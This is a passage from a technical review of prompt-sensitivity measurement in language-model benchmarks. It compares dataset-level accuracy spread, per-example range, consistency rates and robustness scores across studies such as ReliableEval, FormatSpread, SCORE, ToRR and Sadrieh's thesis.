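With 200 answers, these versions estimated the median accurately. The 5th and 95th percentiles, which matter most for robustness, were usually harder to estimate and took more answers. With so few real answers, estimates of these percentiles depend heavily on the statistical model being right.

PromptEval's quantiles describe whole prompts, not single examples, so they can miss variation within rows. Model X's ten exceptions could be distributed so that every prompt has an accuracy of exactly 0.5. All of PromptEval's quantiles would then be 0.5, even though the result on every question changes from prompt to prompt.

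Later work has reused this study's data, which cover 15 models and 100 templates on MMLU. PromptEval handles each model and task separately, whereas *N$^2$* (2025) estimates missing results from similar models and tasks, and recovers the score distributions even with 30% of the entries missing. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) puts confidence intervals around models' scores, either for variation between prompts, by averaging over the questions, or for variation between questions, by averaging over the prompts. Neither version keeps the variation within a row.

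### How many prompts a stable mean requires

In *RELIABLEEVAL*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) ask how many prompts an evaluator needs before the results stop depending on which prompts were chosen. They treat each prompt as a random draw from all equivalent prompts and look for a sample large enough that the mean and variance of a model's score on a dataset are close to their values over all of those prompts.

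The procedure starts with one reference model, which answers the dataset under 100 prompts. The evaluator then takes subsets of every size from 1 to 100 prompts and compares the mean and variance of each subset with those of the full set. The required number of prompts is the smallest size at which 95% of the subsets are within 0.01 of the full-set values. All other models then need only that many prompts. Lior and colleagues recommend publishing the results as a box plot, which shows the median and the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

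In tests of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of prompts needed depended on both the model and the dataset. On MMLU, for example, the published variance of one model's accuracy across prompts was 0.0031, a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, while the variances of two others rounded to zero. The error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. It would therefore take about 120 random prompts to estimate the mean score within one point 95% of the time if the standard deviation were 5.6 points, but only eight if it were 1.4 points.

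The procedure can underestimate how many prompts a model needs when that number is large. All the subsets come from the same 100 prompts, so for any model, a subset's mean must equal the overall mean once the subset includes all 100. The model that needs about 120 prompts would satisfy the rule at about 55. A required number well below 100 is believable, but one that is a large fraction of 100 mostly means that the evaluator should start with a bigger set.

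A small model can be used to choose the number of prompts for a larger one. Llama 3.1 8B needed more prompts than Llama 3.3 70B on all three benchmarks, so the number chosen for the 8B model was also enough for the 70B model. However, this evidence comes from a single pair of related models.

Lior and colleagues say PromptEval is of limited use for generated text because it assumes right-or-wrong scores. This criticism is only partly fair, because Maia Polo and colleagues also discuss graded scores and, in one experiment, fitted their model to win rates by counting everything above 0.5 as a success. Still, that conversion discards information, and ReliableEval doesn't need it because it makes no assumption about how the scores arise.

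ReliableEval can state how many prompts are enough because the mean and variance have fixed values over the whole pool, and estimates from larger samples get closer to them. The range over the whole pool is the gap between the scores of the best and worst possible wordings, and a sample's range will normally fall short of it by an unknown amount. An average range is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of prompts is reported with it.

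## Why the spread of whole-dataset accuracy understates variation on single examples

Many studies of prompt sensitivity calculate a model's accuracy under each prompt and subtract the lowest accuracy from the highest. This *dataset-level spread* is easy to calculate and doesn't require results for individual questions. However, it can be close to zero even when the model's results on most questions change from prompt to prompt.

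### The spread is at most the average range

If $A_j$ is the accuracy of prompt $j$ on the whole dataset, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j$$

In the small table of four questions and five prompts, the best prompt has an accuracy of 0.75 and the others have 0.5, so the spread is 0.25. The average per-example range is 0.5, twice the spread.

The spread can never be the larger of the two. No single prompt is more accurate than the best-case score or less accurate than the worst-case score, and the gap between those two scores is the average range. Therefore

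$$\text{spread} = \text{best prompt} - \text{worst prompt} \le \text{best case} - \text{worst case} = \text{average range}$$

Sadrieh makes the same argument by noting that the maximum of averages is at most the average of maxima. The two are equal only if one prompt scores highest on every example and another scores lowest on every example.

In the small table, prompt 4 gets the highest score on every question, so the accuracy spread hides variation only at the lower end. Prompt 2 fails Q2 and prompts 1, 3 and 5 fail Q3, but all four have the same accuracy.

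Sadrieh's *interaction fraction* is the share of the average range that the spread misses:

$$\text{interaction fraction} = 1 - \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{average range}}$$

For the small table it is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A value of 0 means one template is best for every question and another is worst for every question. A value of 1 means all the templates are equally accurate overall, even though their results on single questions differ.

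The interaction fraction doesn't show how large the variation is. A model whose scores barely vary, with an average range of 0.02 and a spread of 0.001, still has a fraction of 0.95, so the fraction is best reported together with the range.

### How much the spread missed in four fine-tuned models

Sadrieh calculated the interaction fraction for four models on 11 test datasets, each with between 5 and 15 templates. The average was 54%, so comparing only the best and worst templates would have missed more than half of the variation on single examples. These are some of the results, in percent, averaged over all the training methods in the thesis:

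| Dataset | Templates | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 9 | 80 | 78 | 93 | 51 |
| ANLI, second round | 15 | 73 | 81 | 90 | 59 |
| RTE | 9 | 65 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| StoryCloze | 5 | 44 | 71 | 75 | 29 |
| CB | 15 | 36 | 31 | 52 | 15 |
| WinoGrande | 6 | 38 | 26 | 21 | 47 |
| HellaSwag | 5 | 21 | 7 | 18 | 15 |
| Average of all 11 | | 57 | 53 | 66 | 41 |

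Averaged over the four models, the fraction is above 70% on WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and on ANLI, where it decides whether a statement follows from a passage. On HellaSwag it is only 15%, because a few templates do badly on nearly all the examples. Comparing whole-dataset accuracies therefore reveals most of the variation on HellaSwag.

The overall average of 54% includes ANLI's three rounds as three of the 11 datasets, and all three have high fractions. Counting ANLI once would lower the average to about 50%.

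A high fraction also doesn't prove that particular templates suit particular questions, because guessing can raise it close to 100%, just as it can raise the prompt's share of the variance. ANLI consists of questions written to make language models answer incorrectly, so guessing may explain part of its high fraction, especially for the two smallest models.

The fraction was lower in the larger model of each family. (The thesis's text puts the larger Llama at 50%, but its results for the separate datasets average 53%.) The smaller models also had several times as much per-example variance as the larger ones. The gap between the best and worst templates shrank from 0.287 in the smaller Llama to 0.217 in the larger one, but it was wider in the larger Qwen than in the smaller one. An evaluator who looked only at this gap would conclude that the larger Qwen was less robust, while the per-example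 variance indicates that it was more robust.

Model size may not be the only cause, because Sadrieh trained all the weights of the two small models but trained the two large ones with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

The two methods that nearly halved the small models' per-example variance barely changed the gap in accuracy between the best and worst templates. Sadrieh looked at six questions from COPA, a dataset in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The ordinarily trained model split its answers to these questions roughly evenly across templates. After training with one of the new methods, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of the six. Yet it still got five right with the best template, and only one more than before with the worst.

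The example shows how variation on single questions can differ from variation in whole-dataset accuracy, but it exaggerates the improvement. Sadrieh picked the six questions because the first model varied most on them, so almost any other model would have looked steadier.

### A large spread is informative, but a small one may not be

Because the spread is a lower bound, a large spread is strong evidence of variation on single questions. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known examples. It measured accuracy on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks while varying only the format of the prompts, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of answer options.

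With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points, so at least 76% of the questions in that task must have changed between right and wrong. In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Its accuracy was 82.6% with spaces after the words "passage" and "answer", but 4.3% with colons, which is far worse than random guessing.

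Ten formats are a small sample of the possible ones, so Sclar and colleagues also developed FormatSpread, a method for finding the extremes without running every format on every question. It treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payouts:

1. Make a rough estimate of each format's accuracy, with a wide margin of uncertainty at first.
2. Draw a plausible accuracy for each format from its estimate, and pick the format with the highest draw.
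3. Test that format on a small batch of new questions and update its estimate.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then spend the other half looking for the worst format in the same way.

The method collects most of its answers on formats that might score best or worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, it came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally came within four. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a maximum of 56, and measuring this cost less than $10 per task.

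Like the per-example range, the spread grows as evaluators add prompts. Going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of the tasks. The study tested only old models, so its numbers don't describe current ones, but the method and the dependence on the number of formats are still relevant.

A small spread is much harder to interpret. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions and up to ten answer options instead of four. Wang and colleagues tested models on both benchmarks with 24 reasonable prompts. Accuracy typically moved by 4 to 5 points on MMLU, with a maximum of 11, and by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, with a maximum of 3.7. They concluded that MMLU-Pro gives more consistent and reliable results.

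This is a reasonable conclusion about a model's total score, but total scores can hide large variation on single questions. Suppose a coin toss decided whether a model got each question right, with a new toss for every prompt. On 12,000 questions, the standard deviation of each prompt's accuracy would be 0.5/√12,000, or 0.46 percentage points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of 24 such accuracies is about 3.9 standard deviations, or 1.8 percentage points. This model would therefore have about the same spread as the models in the MMLU-Pro test, but its average per-example range would be almost exactly 1.

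Even the small spread may depend on the choice of prompts. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested nine open models on MMLU-Pro with ten prompts of their own. After they removed the most harmful prompt, accuracy still varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model. Some of their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and others didn't, which probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues had found that such reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 19 points.

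### The same accuracy from different answers

SCORE also reports a *consistency rate*, which measures stability on single questions. For each question, it compares the model's final answers under every pair of prompts and computes the share of pairs that match, even if the answers are wrong. The consistency rate is the average of this share over all questions.

The consistency rate is similar to one minus the PromptSensiScore, but stricter. If a model answers B under one prompt and C under another when the correct answer is D, both answers score 0, so they count as agreeing under the PromptSensiScore but as different under the consistency rate.

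NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* lists accuracy and consistency for six models. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, in percent:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest | Spread | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 71.0 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 3.1 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 3.3 | 62.2 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 53.5 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 2.7 | 48.0 |
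| Llama 3 70B | 51.3 | 49.7 | 54.2 | 4.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 4.3 | 42.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 42.9 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 38.3 |

The accuracies of Mistral Large lie within 3.1 points of each other, yet about a third of the pairs of answers don't match. (These figures combine the ten prompts with five runs of a single prompt in which the model chose its words partly at random, so wording isn't responsible for all of the mismatches.)

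Some mismatches are between two wrong answers and don't affect accuracy, but these can't account for all the mismatches. If a model solved the same problems every time, all the pairs of answers to those problems would match, and its consistency rate couldn't be lower than its mean accuracy. In the table it is lower for all six models. Unless the software often failed to recognize equivalent answers, each model must have solved some problems on some runs and failed them on others, with the gains and losses largely cancelling out.

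The two measures also differ on which benchmark is more stable. All six models have a smaller spread on MATH than on MMLU-Pro but a lower consistency rate. This is partly because MMLU-Pro offers at most ten options, so two wrong answers match more often than on MATH, where a wrong answer can be almost anything.

The spread is also more sensitive than the consistency rate to a single bad prompt. One of SCORE's ten prompts lowered every model's accuracy on both multiple-choice benchmarks, possibly because it told the model both to reply with only a single letter and to end with a sentence containing that letter. Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded this prompt from their analysis to avoid exaggerating, and reported a spread of 6.3 points for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro. On the leaderboard, which seems to include the prompt, the spread is 15.5 points. The consistency rate hardly differs, at 74%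 in the paper and 73% on the leaderboard.

Paraphrases can also change many results without changing accuracy. In the clearest case from Faghih and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% on TruthfulQA with the original wording, and the same accuracy when each question was given its most common verdict across all the wordings. Yet the two verdicts differed on 23.1% of the questions. Verdicts could be right, wrong or not attempted, so some of these changes may have been between a wrong answer and no answer. Among the rest, the model must have gained as many right answers as it lost.

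Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, found the same with models that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions caused no statistically detectable change in accuracy for any of four systems, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers. They point out that the same case should always lead to the same diagnosis, so a stable average offers little reassurance for clinical use. Across six other benchmarks, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 15% to 30% of questions received at least two different answers when reworded.

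The same arithmetic applies to tests that measure how often a model does something, such as lying, trying to persuade or flattering the user. Suppose a model flatters the user in 30 of 100 test conversations under one wording and in 30 under another. They could be the same 30 conversations, or the model's behaviour could have changed in as many as 60. A developer who reports only the rate of 30% can't tell these cases apart. Fewer changes can be hidden when the rate is very low or very high. If the rate is 2% under both wordings, the behaviour can have changed in at most 4 of the 100 conversations.

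### Model size and the spread

Larger models are generally more accurate, so one might expect them to have smaller spreads. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested this with ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of five benchmarks. They calculated the spread over four prompt variants: a paraphrase, a different position for the instruction, three solved examples, and a prompt that implied the task without stating it directly. Some of the results, as differences in accuracy between 0 and 1, are:

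| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 billion | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1 billion | 0.028 | 0.610 | 0.084 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.084 | 0.374 | 0.106 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 7.0 billion | 0.916 | 0.754 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 billion | 0.500 | 0.374 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 0.096 | 0.236 | 0.188 |

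In SST-2, models classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and in AG News they classify news items by topic. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between model size and spread ranged from −0.24 on AG News to 0.47 on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. None of the five correlations was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to robustness among small models. Phi-4-mini has about half as many parameters as Mistral 7B, but its spread on SST-2 was a sixth as large. The result is weaker evidence that size has no effect. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would easily miss a moderate relationship. The sample also provides no evidence about much larger models.

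A model's spread on one benchmark doesn't predict its spread on another. Qwen2.5 3B had the smallest spread of the ten models on SST-2 but the second-largest on AG News. Mistral 7B had the second-largest spread on SST-2 and the smallest on MMLU-Pro, at 0.014. It answered only about 28% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, though, and the spread doesn't show whether it got the same ones right under every prompt.

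The distilled DeepSeek model's spread of 0.916 on SST-2 means its worst accuracy was at most 0.084. Guessing between positive and negative would get about half the answers right, so such a low accuracy more likely comes from the form of the replies than from misjudged reviews.

One of the four variants moved the instruction from next to the question to before the text. When Karmakar and Chatterjee looked at five of the models in more detail, this move lowered accuracy for all five on both SST-2 and AG News, by between 6 and 47 points. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, it did not consistently lower accuracy, and the changes reached about 6 points in one direction and about 4 in the other.

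### When the whole-dataset figure is the right one

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort incoming emails, always with the same template. Its customers can't change the template, so how one email would have fared under other templates doesn't matter in practice. The company only needs to know which template sorts the most emails correctly. In the small table, it would pick prompt 4, and the spread of 0.25 is the most accuracy it could lose by picking another. Sclar and colleagues likewise consider it valid for people who build systems on top of language models to choose a single format that works well enough. The company should still check the winning template on fresh emails, because the best of many measured accuracies is partly luck.

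Whole-dataset accuracies are also good for finding templates to avoid, such as those that separate the instruction from a short text or add the harmful padding seen in Brittlebench.

The spread also matters for leaderboards, which rank models by overall accuracy. Sclar and colleagues found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, the order reversed by at least 2 points under a second format 14% of the time. In most of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that the lead of Llama 3.1 405B over Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro could be 1 point or 12, depending on the order of the answer options.

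Choosing a better template can remove only the part of the variation that the questions share. If the average range is 0.40 and the interaction fraction is 75%, the spread is 0.10, so switching from the worst template to the best raises accuracy by 0.10 but leaves most of the variation on single questions. A company with a customer-facing assistant might therefore use the spread to choose its fixed instructions, then measure the per-example range over the different ways customers phrase their questions.

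## What a robustness score adds to mean accuracy

A model that gets every question wrong under every prompt has a perfect range-based robustness score $R$ of 1, so $R$ is no use on its own.

ToRR contains a case close to this. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for two of the benchmark's ten datasets. On FinQA, a dataset of questions about company accounts, Llama 3.1 8B has a performance score of 0.04, by far the lowest of the 14 models, and a robustness score of 0.63, the highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest performance score, 0.47, but a robustness score of only 0.59.

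Llama 3.1 8B's robustness on FinQA comes mostly from questions it got wrong every time. Each answer is either right or wrong, so with 100 questions and 35 table layouts, a performance of 0.04 means about 140 right answers out of 3,500. An $R$ of 0.63 means that 63 questions had the same result in every layout and 37 had mixed results. Each mixed question accounts for at least one right answer, and each question that was right every time accounts for 35, so at most three of the 63 can have been right every time. The model therefore got at least 60 of the 100 questions wrong in all 35 layouts.

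### Leaving out the questions a model never solves

Sadrieh fixes this by averaging the variance over only the *solvable* examples, those the model answers correctly under at least one prompt. In the table of four questions, Q1, Q2 and Q3 are solvable and Q4 is not, so the average variance is (0 + 0.16 + 0.24)/3 = 0.133, compared with 0.10 over all four. When answers are graded on a scale, solvability needs a cutoff. In the thesis's main experiments, an example counts as solvable if at least one answer has a Rouge-L score of 0.375 or more.

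For right-or-wrong scores, the share of solvable questions is simply the best-case score. Dividing the average variance by it gives the same result, 0.10/0.75 = 0.133. The range works the same way:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average range}}{\text{best case}} = \frac{\text{worst case}}{\text{best case}}$$

The ratio on the right is the share of solvable questions that the model gets right under every prompt. For the small table, it is 0.25/0.75, or one in three. On FinQA, the ratio sensibly ranks Gemini 1.5 Pro above Llama 3.1 8B. Llama gets at most 3 of its 40 solvable questions right under every prompt, a ratio of at most 0.08, while a similar count gives Gemini a ratio of at least 0.14.

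Even with this repair, a model can still look steadier when its accuracy falls, because each model is now scored on its own set of questions. A stronger model's set includes harder questions, on which its results are more likely to vary across prompts. Suppose the model in the small table learned to solve Q4 under one of the five prompts. Its mean accuracy would rise from 0.55 to 0.60, but its variance over solvable questions would also rise, from 0.133 to 0.14. If it instead stopped solving Q3 altogether, its accuracy would fall to 0.45 and its variance to 0.08.

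This happened to one of the six COPA questions that Sadrieh examined by hand. The ordinarily trained model got it right under three of seven templates. After training with one of the variance-reducing methods, the model got it wrong under all seven, so the question drops out of the average under right-or-wrong scoring.

Like the range, the set of solvable questions grows with the number of prompts. An evaluator could avoid both problems by giving two models the same prompts and comparing them only on questions that both solve at least once. That comparison is fair, but it leaves out the questions that only one model solves.

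### The case for measuring robustness less

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, all of whom also worked on ToRR, argue that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness. They reason that once a model has mastered a task, the questions are easy for it however they are worded. Most robustness studies use difficult tasks, so models look more brittle in them than they would on tasks they do well. If they are right, models will become robust on today's hard tasks simply by getting better at them.

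To test the idea, they ran nine open-weight models on six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, in which a model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA. They took 100 questions from each dataset and asked each one in 24 configurations:

- two phrasings of the prompt
- two or four solved examples
- no noise, another character in place of the spaces, or random strings at both ends
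- two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words

They measured robustness by *output consistency*, the share of questions on which a model gives the same final answer in every configuration, whether or not that answer is correct. They chose this measure to avoid calculating robustness and performance from the same scores.

Across 54 model-dataset combinations, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in output consistency. On IMDB, for example, all nine models had accuracies of 95% to 97% and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Judging by the published accuracies, the fitted line typically predicts a model's consistency to within only about 6 percentage points. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness on ToRR. They conclude that very high performance on a task is a good sign that a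 model is consistent enough to deploy on it.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar relationship within a single model. They took 12,000 instructions, had a language model rewrite each one ten times, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average grade had a lower standard deviation across the original and its ten rewrites, and the average grade explained 70% of the variance in the standard deviation.

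Part of that relationship is arithmetic. If ten answers score 94 and the eleventh scores 10, the bad answer lowers the mean by about 8 points and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 24. Some of the rewrites also added irrelevant background or deliberate vagueness, so they were not strictly equivalent to the original. The relationship had exceptions. Xie and colleagues call one group of instructions "Consistent Mediocrity" because the grades in that group were lower and steadier than the median.

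### Does 92.4% mean that accuracy is enough?

An accurate model will be fairly consistent by chance, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their results with a chance baseline. If a model has an accuracy of $P$ in every configuration and its successes are independent, it gets a question right in all 24 configurations with probability $P^{24}$, which is 48% for an accuracy of 97%. The models were far above the baseline on every dataset, by an average of 43 percentage points on IMDB and 63 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

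However, the baseline assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 94 of 100 reviews right and guesses on the other six. Its accuracy is also 97%, but it is consistent on at least 94 reviews, nearly twice as many as the baseline predicts. Any model whose errors are concentrated on a few hard questions will be more consistent than the baseline predicts. This shows that its errors cluster, but not that it handles rewording better than its accuracy would suggest.

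The correlation between accuracy and consistency probably comes mostly from differences between datasets. The nine models' average accuracy falls from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, while the models differ much less from one another on the same dataset. Differences between the six datasets account for about 87% of the variance in the published accuracies. The fitted line is therefore good evidence that models are more consistent on easier tasks, but weaker evidence that the more accurate model on a given task is also the more consistent one, which is what a company choosing a model for that task needs to know.

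The correlation between performance and robustness differs sharply between the two ToRR datasets. On WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, it is 0.98 across the 14 models. On FinQA it is −0.11, or 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B. Even on WikiTQ, three weak models account for much of the correlation, and some of the others are more or less robust than their performance would suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2 72B have nearly equal performance (0.85 and 0.86) but robustness scores of 0.61 and 0.75. Llama 3.1 8B has lower performance than Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 0.80, but a higher robustness score, at 0.67.

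The clearest counterexample comes from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' experiment. On BoolQ, OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, at about 94%, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, this 22-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. On MMLU, the two models were 6 points apart in accuracy and 40 points apart in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept that models differ in this way, but consider the differences modest next to the overall trend.

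They also report that phrasing, solved examples, noise and temperature each explained at most about half a percent of the variation in scores. They infer from this that the changes act as interchangeable noise. But this analysis measures whether a setting raises or lowers scores across the whole dataset. Like the dataset-level spread, that effect can be tiny even when many individual answers change.

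The advice about deployment seems too optimistic for tasks where the same case must always get the same answer. Even on IMDB, the easiest dataset, between 6 and 19 of every 100 reviews received at least two different answers. (Some of these changes may be due to temperature.)

### How far accuracy limits each measure

When answers are scored right or wrong, a mean accuracy of $P$ limits the average variance across equivalent prompts to $P(1-P)$, which is only 0.029 at an accuracy of 0.97.

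The range has far more room, because each wrong answer can fall on a different question. For $K$ prompts and $P \ge 0.5$,

$$\text{average range} \le \min\bigl(1,\; K(1-P)\bigr)$$

With 35 prompts and an accuracy of 0.97, $K(1-P)$ is 1.05, so the average range can still be 1. The model would fail every single question under at least one prompt. These are the limits for several accuracies:

| Mean accuracy | Highest average variance | Highest average range, 5 prompts | 24 prompts | 35 prompts |
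|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

With $K$ prompts, the average range can reach 1 until accuracy rises above $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.80 for five prompts, 0.96 for 24 and 0.97 for 35. Above that threshold, accuracy over the same prompts begins to guarantee some stability.

Every measure of variation can be close to zero at any accuracy, because a model may get the same questions wrong in every configuration. A model that averages 97% accuracy over 24 configurations could be consistent on as few as 28% of IMDB reviews or on all of them. The nine models were near the top of that range, but this could not have been deduced from their accuracy. At the 94% accuracy that the gpt-oss models achieved on BoolQ, output consistency could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

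Because of these limits, the range and the worst-case score are more likely than the variance to add something to mean accuracy when a model is very accurate. The variance can then only be small, but the other two measures can still distinguish a model that always fails on the same few questions from one that occasionally fails on many.

Measuring robustness need not require extra model runs. The accuracy that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use as a predictor is an average over all 24 configurations, so an evaluator who has calculated it already has every score in the table and only needs to find the minimum and maximum in each row. Dropping the robustness score would save money only if the evaluator also went back to a single prompt, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues don't test how well accuracy on one prompt predicts consistency.

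### Training that changes one without the other

Correlations between accuracy and robustness across existing models can't show whether higher accuracy causes robustness or whether both have another cause. Changing how a model is trained is a better test. Sadrieh trained the same base models on the same questions and varied only how the training used the different templates.

Four of the methods differ only in which templates they use and when. The simplest trains on one template per dataset. The other three use several templates. One shuffles all the examples together, another goes through the templates one at a time, and the third puts all versions of a question in the same batch (the group of texts the model learns from before its weights change). Two more methods add an explicit training goal. PPCL penalizes the model for giving different probabilities to the possible answers when the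 template changes, and CoIN makes the model's internal representations of a question more similar across templates.

The last two, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, calculate a separate set of weight updates for each template. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest 20% of each template's updates, while Prompt-DARE discards 20% at random. For each weight, both methods then add up the remaining updates across templates and average only those with the same sign as the total.

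These are the results for the two small models on tasks they had not trained on. The score is the average Rouge-L, and the variance is over solvable examples:

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B: score | Variance | Qwen3 0.6B: score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First template only | 0.481 | 0.149 | 0.521 | 0.133 |
| All shuffled | 0.522 | 0.114 | 0.548 | 0.124 |
| One template at a time | 0.540 | 0.115 | 0.539 | 0.124 |
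| All in one batch | 0.504 | 0.119 | 0.547 | 0.111 |
| PPCL | 0.521 | 0.124 | 0.511 | 0.143 |
| CoIN | 0.510 | 0.119 | 0.545 | 0.130 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.541 | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.481 | 0.063 | 0.540 | 0.056 |

A model's average score does not determine its robustness. For Llama 3.2 1B, training on the first template and training with Prompt-DARE led to the same average score, 0.481, but the variance was 0.149 with the first template and 0.063 with Prompt-DARE. Training on the templates one after another raised the average by 0.059 over the single template, more than any other method, but the variance was 0.115, still higher than with Prompt-DARE.

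Training directly for consistency did not reliably improve it either. PPCL made the Llama models more consistent on the kinds of task and template they were trained on, but the improvement did not carry over to new tasks. On Qwen3 0.6B, PPCL produced the lowest average score and the highest variance in the table.

The size of the effect depends on the scoring. Sadrieh also gave the models the answer options and scored them right or wrong by whether they assigned the highest probability to the correct one. With this score, the advantage of Prompt-TIES almost disappears. For Llama 3.2 1B, the variance was 0.151 with Prompt-TIES and 0.165 with shuffled templates, and for Qwen3 0.6B it was 0.063 and 0.064. Sadrieh prefers Rouge-L because users see the written answer, and a model may rank the options correctly but still write something different under each template.

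Partial credit probably explains some of the gap. With the cutoff of 0.375, a question counts as solvable even if the model's best answer only partly matches the reference. When Sadrieh counted only questions with a full match under at least one template, the variance on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.067 to 0.095 for Prompt-TIES, but only from 0.114 to 0.121 for shuffled templates. This shrank the advantage of Prompt-TIES from 41% to 21%. On Qwen3 0.6B, the advantage shrank from 55% to 40%. It seems that the Prompt-TIES models often gave partly right answers under every template, and the cutoff, which is meant to exclude questions a model consistently fails, doesn't exclude these.

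The two larger models don't show the same separation. For Llama 3.1 8B, PPCL had both the lowest variance and almost the highest average score. Sadrieh suspects that Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE don't suit LoRA, the method used to train the larger models.

Other evidence comes from changing the prompt instead of the model. In ProSA, adding solved examples to the prompt lowered sensitivity on science questions while accuracy barely changed. Xie and colleagues built a tool that adds technical terms and explicit instructions to a prompt. They report that it reduced variation in programming tasks by 40.7% with no loss in average quality. But the tool makes requests more specific, so the improved prompts are not equivalent to the originals.

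In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) make the most general argument for treating robustness and mean accuracy separately. In their view, a model has generalized only if it behaves the same way when the same request is presented differently, so high accuracy is necessary but not enough. They tested eleven models on 16 prompts from each of six datasets, varying the prompts' politeness, typography, length and sentence form. They compared the reply to each variant with the reply to the original prompt, in both wording and meaning.

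Omar and colleagues found that the meaning of replies changed about twice as much for the newer Gemma 4 E4B as for the older Gemma 7B (0.178 against 0.084, where 0 means no change). They take this as evidence that more capable models are not automatically steadier. But they didn't grade the replies as right or wrong, so their experiment doesn't test whether steadiness is linked to accuracy. A reply can also change without getting worse, for example by mentioning a different detail.

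How the models rank on robustness also depends on what is supposed to stay the same. GPT-5.4 changed the wording of its answers more than Gemini 2.5 Flash did (0.41 against 0.31), but changed their meaning only about half as much (0.056 against 0.105). Stability of the score matters most for users who care mainly about whether the answer is right, while stability of the wording may matter more for a company that needs standard replies to customers.

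Even Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost accuracy when the prompts changed in Brittlebench, which did grade the answers. Overall, the evidence supports a weaker version of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' claim. Models are usually steadier on tasks they do well, and a model that is almost perfect over many prompts has to be fairly steady. But models of similar accuracy can differ a lot in robustness, and buyers most often have to choose between such models.

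### Two scores side by side

The simplest way to report performance and robustness is side by side, as ToRR does. Llama 3.1 8B's robustness of 0.63 on FinQA is unimpressive next to its performance of 0.04. Separate scores also let readers weigh the trade-off themselves, since they may know how much harm a wrong or inconsistent answer would do.

One model can score higher on performance and another on robustness, and a long leaderboard has many such pairs. One way to narrow the choice is to plot performance against robustness and keep only the *frontier*. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. On WikiTQ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest performance and robustness, so it is the only model on the frontier.

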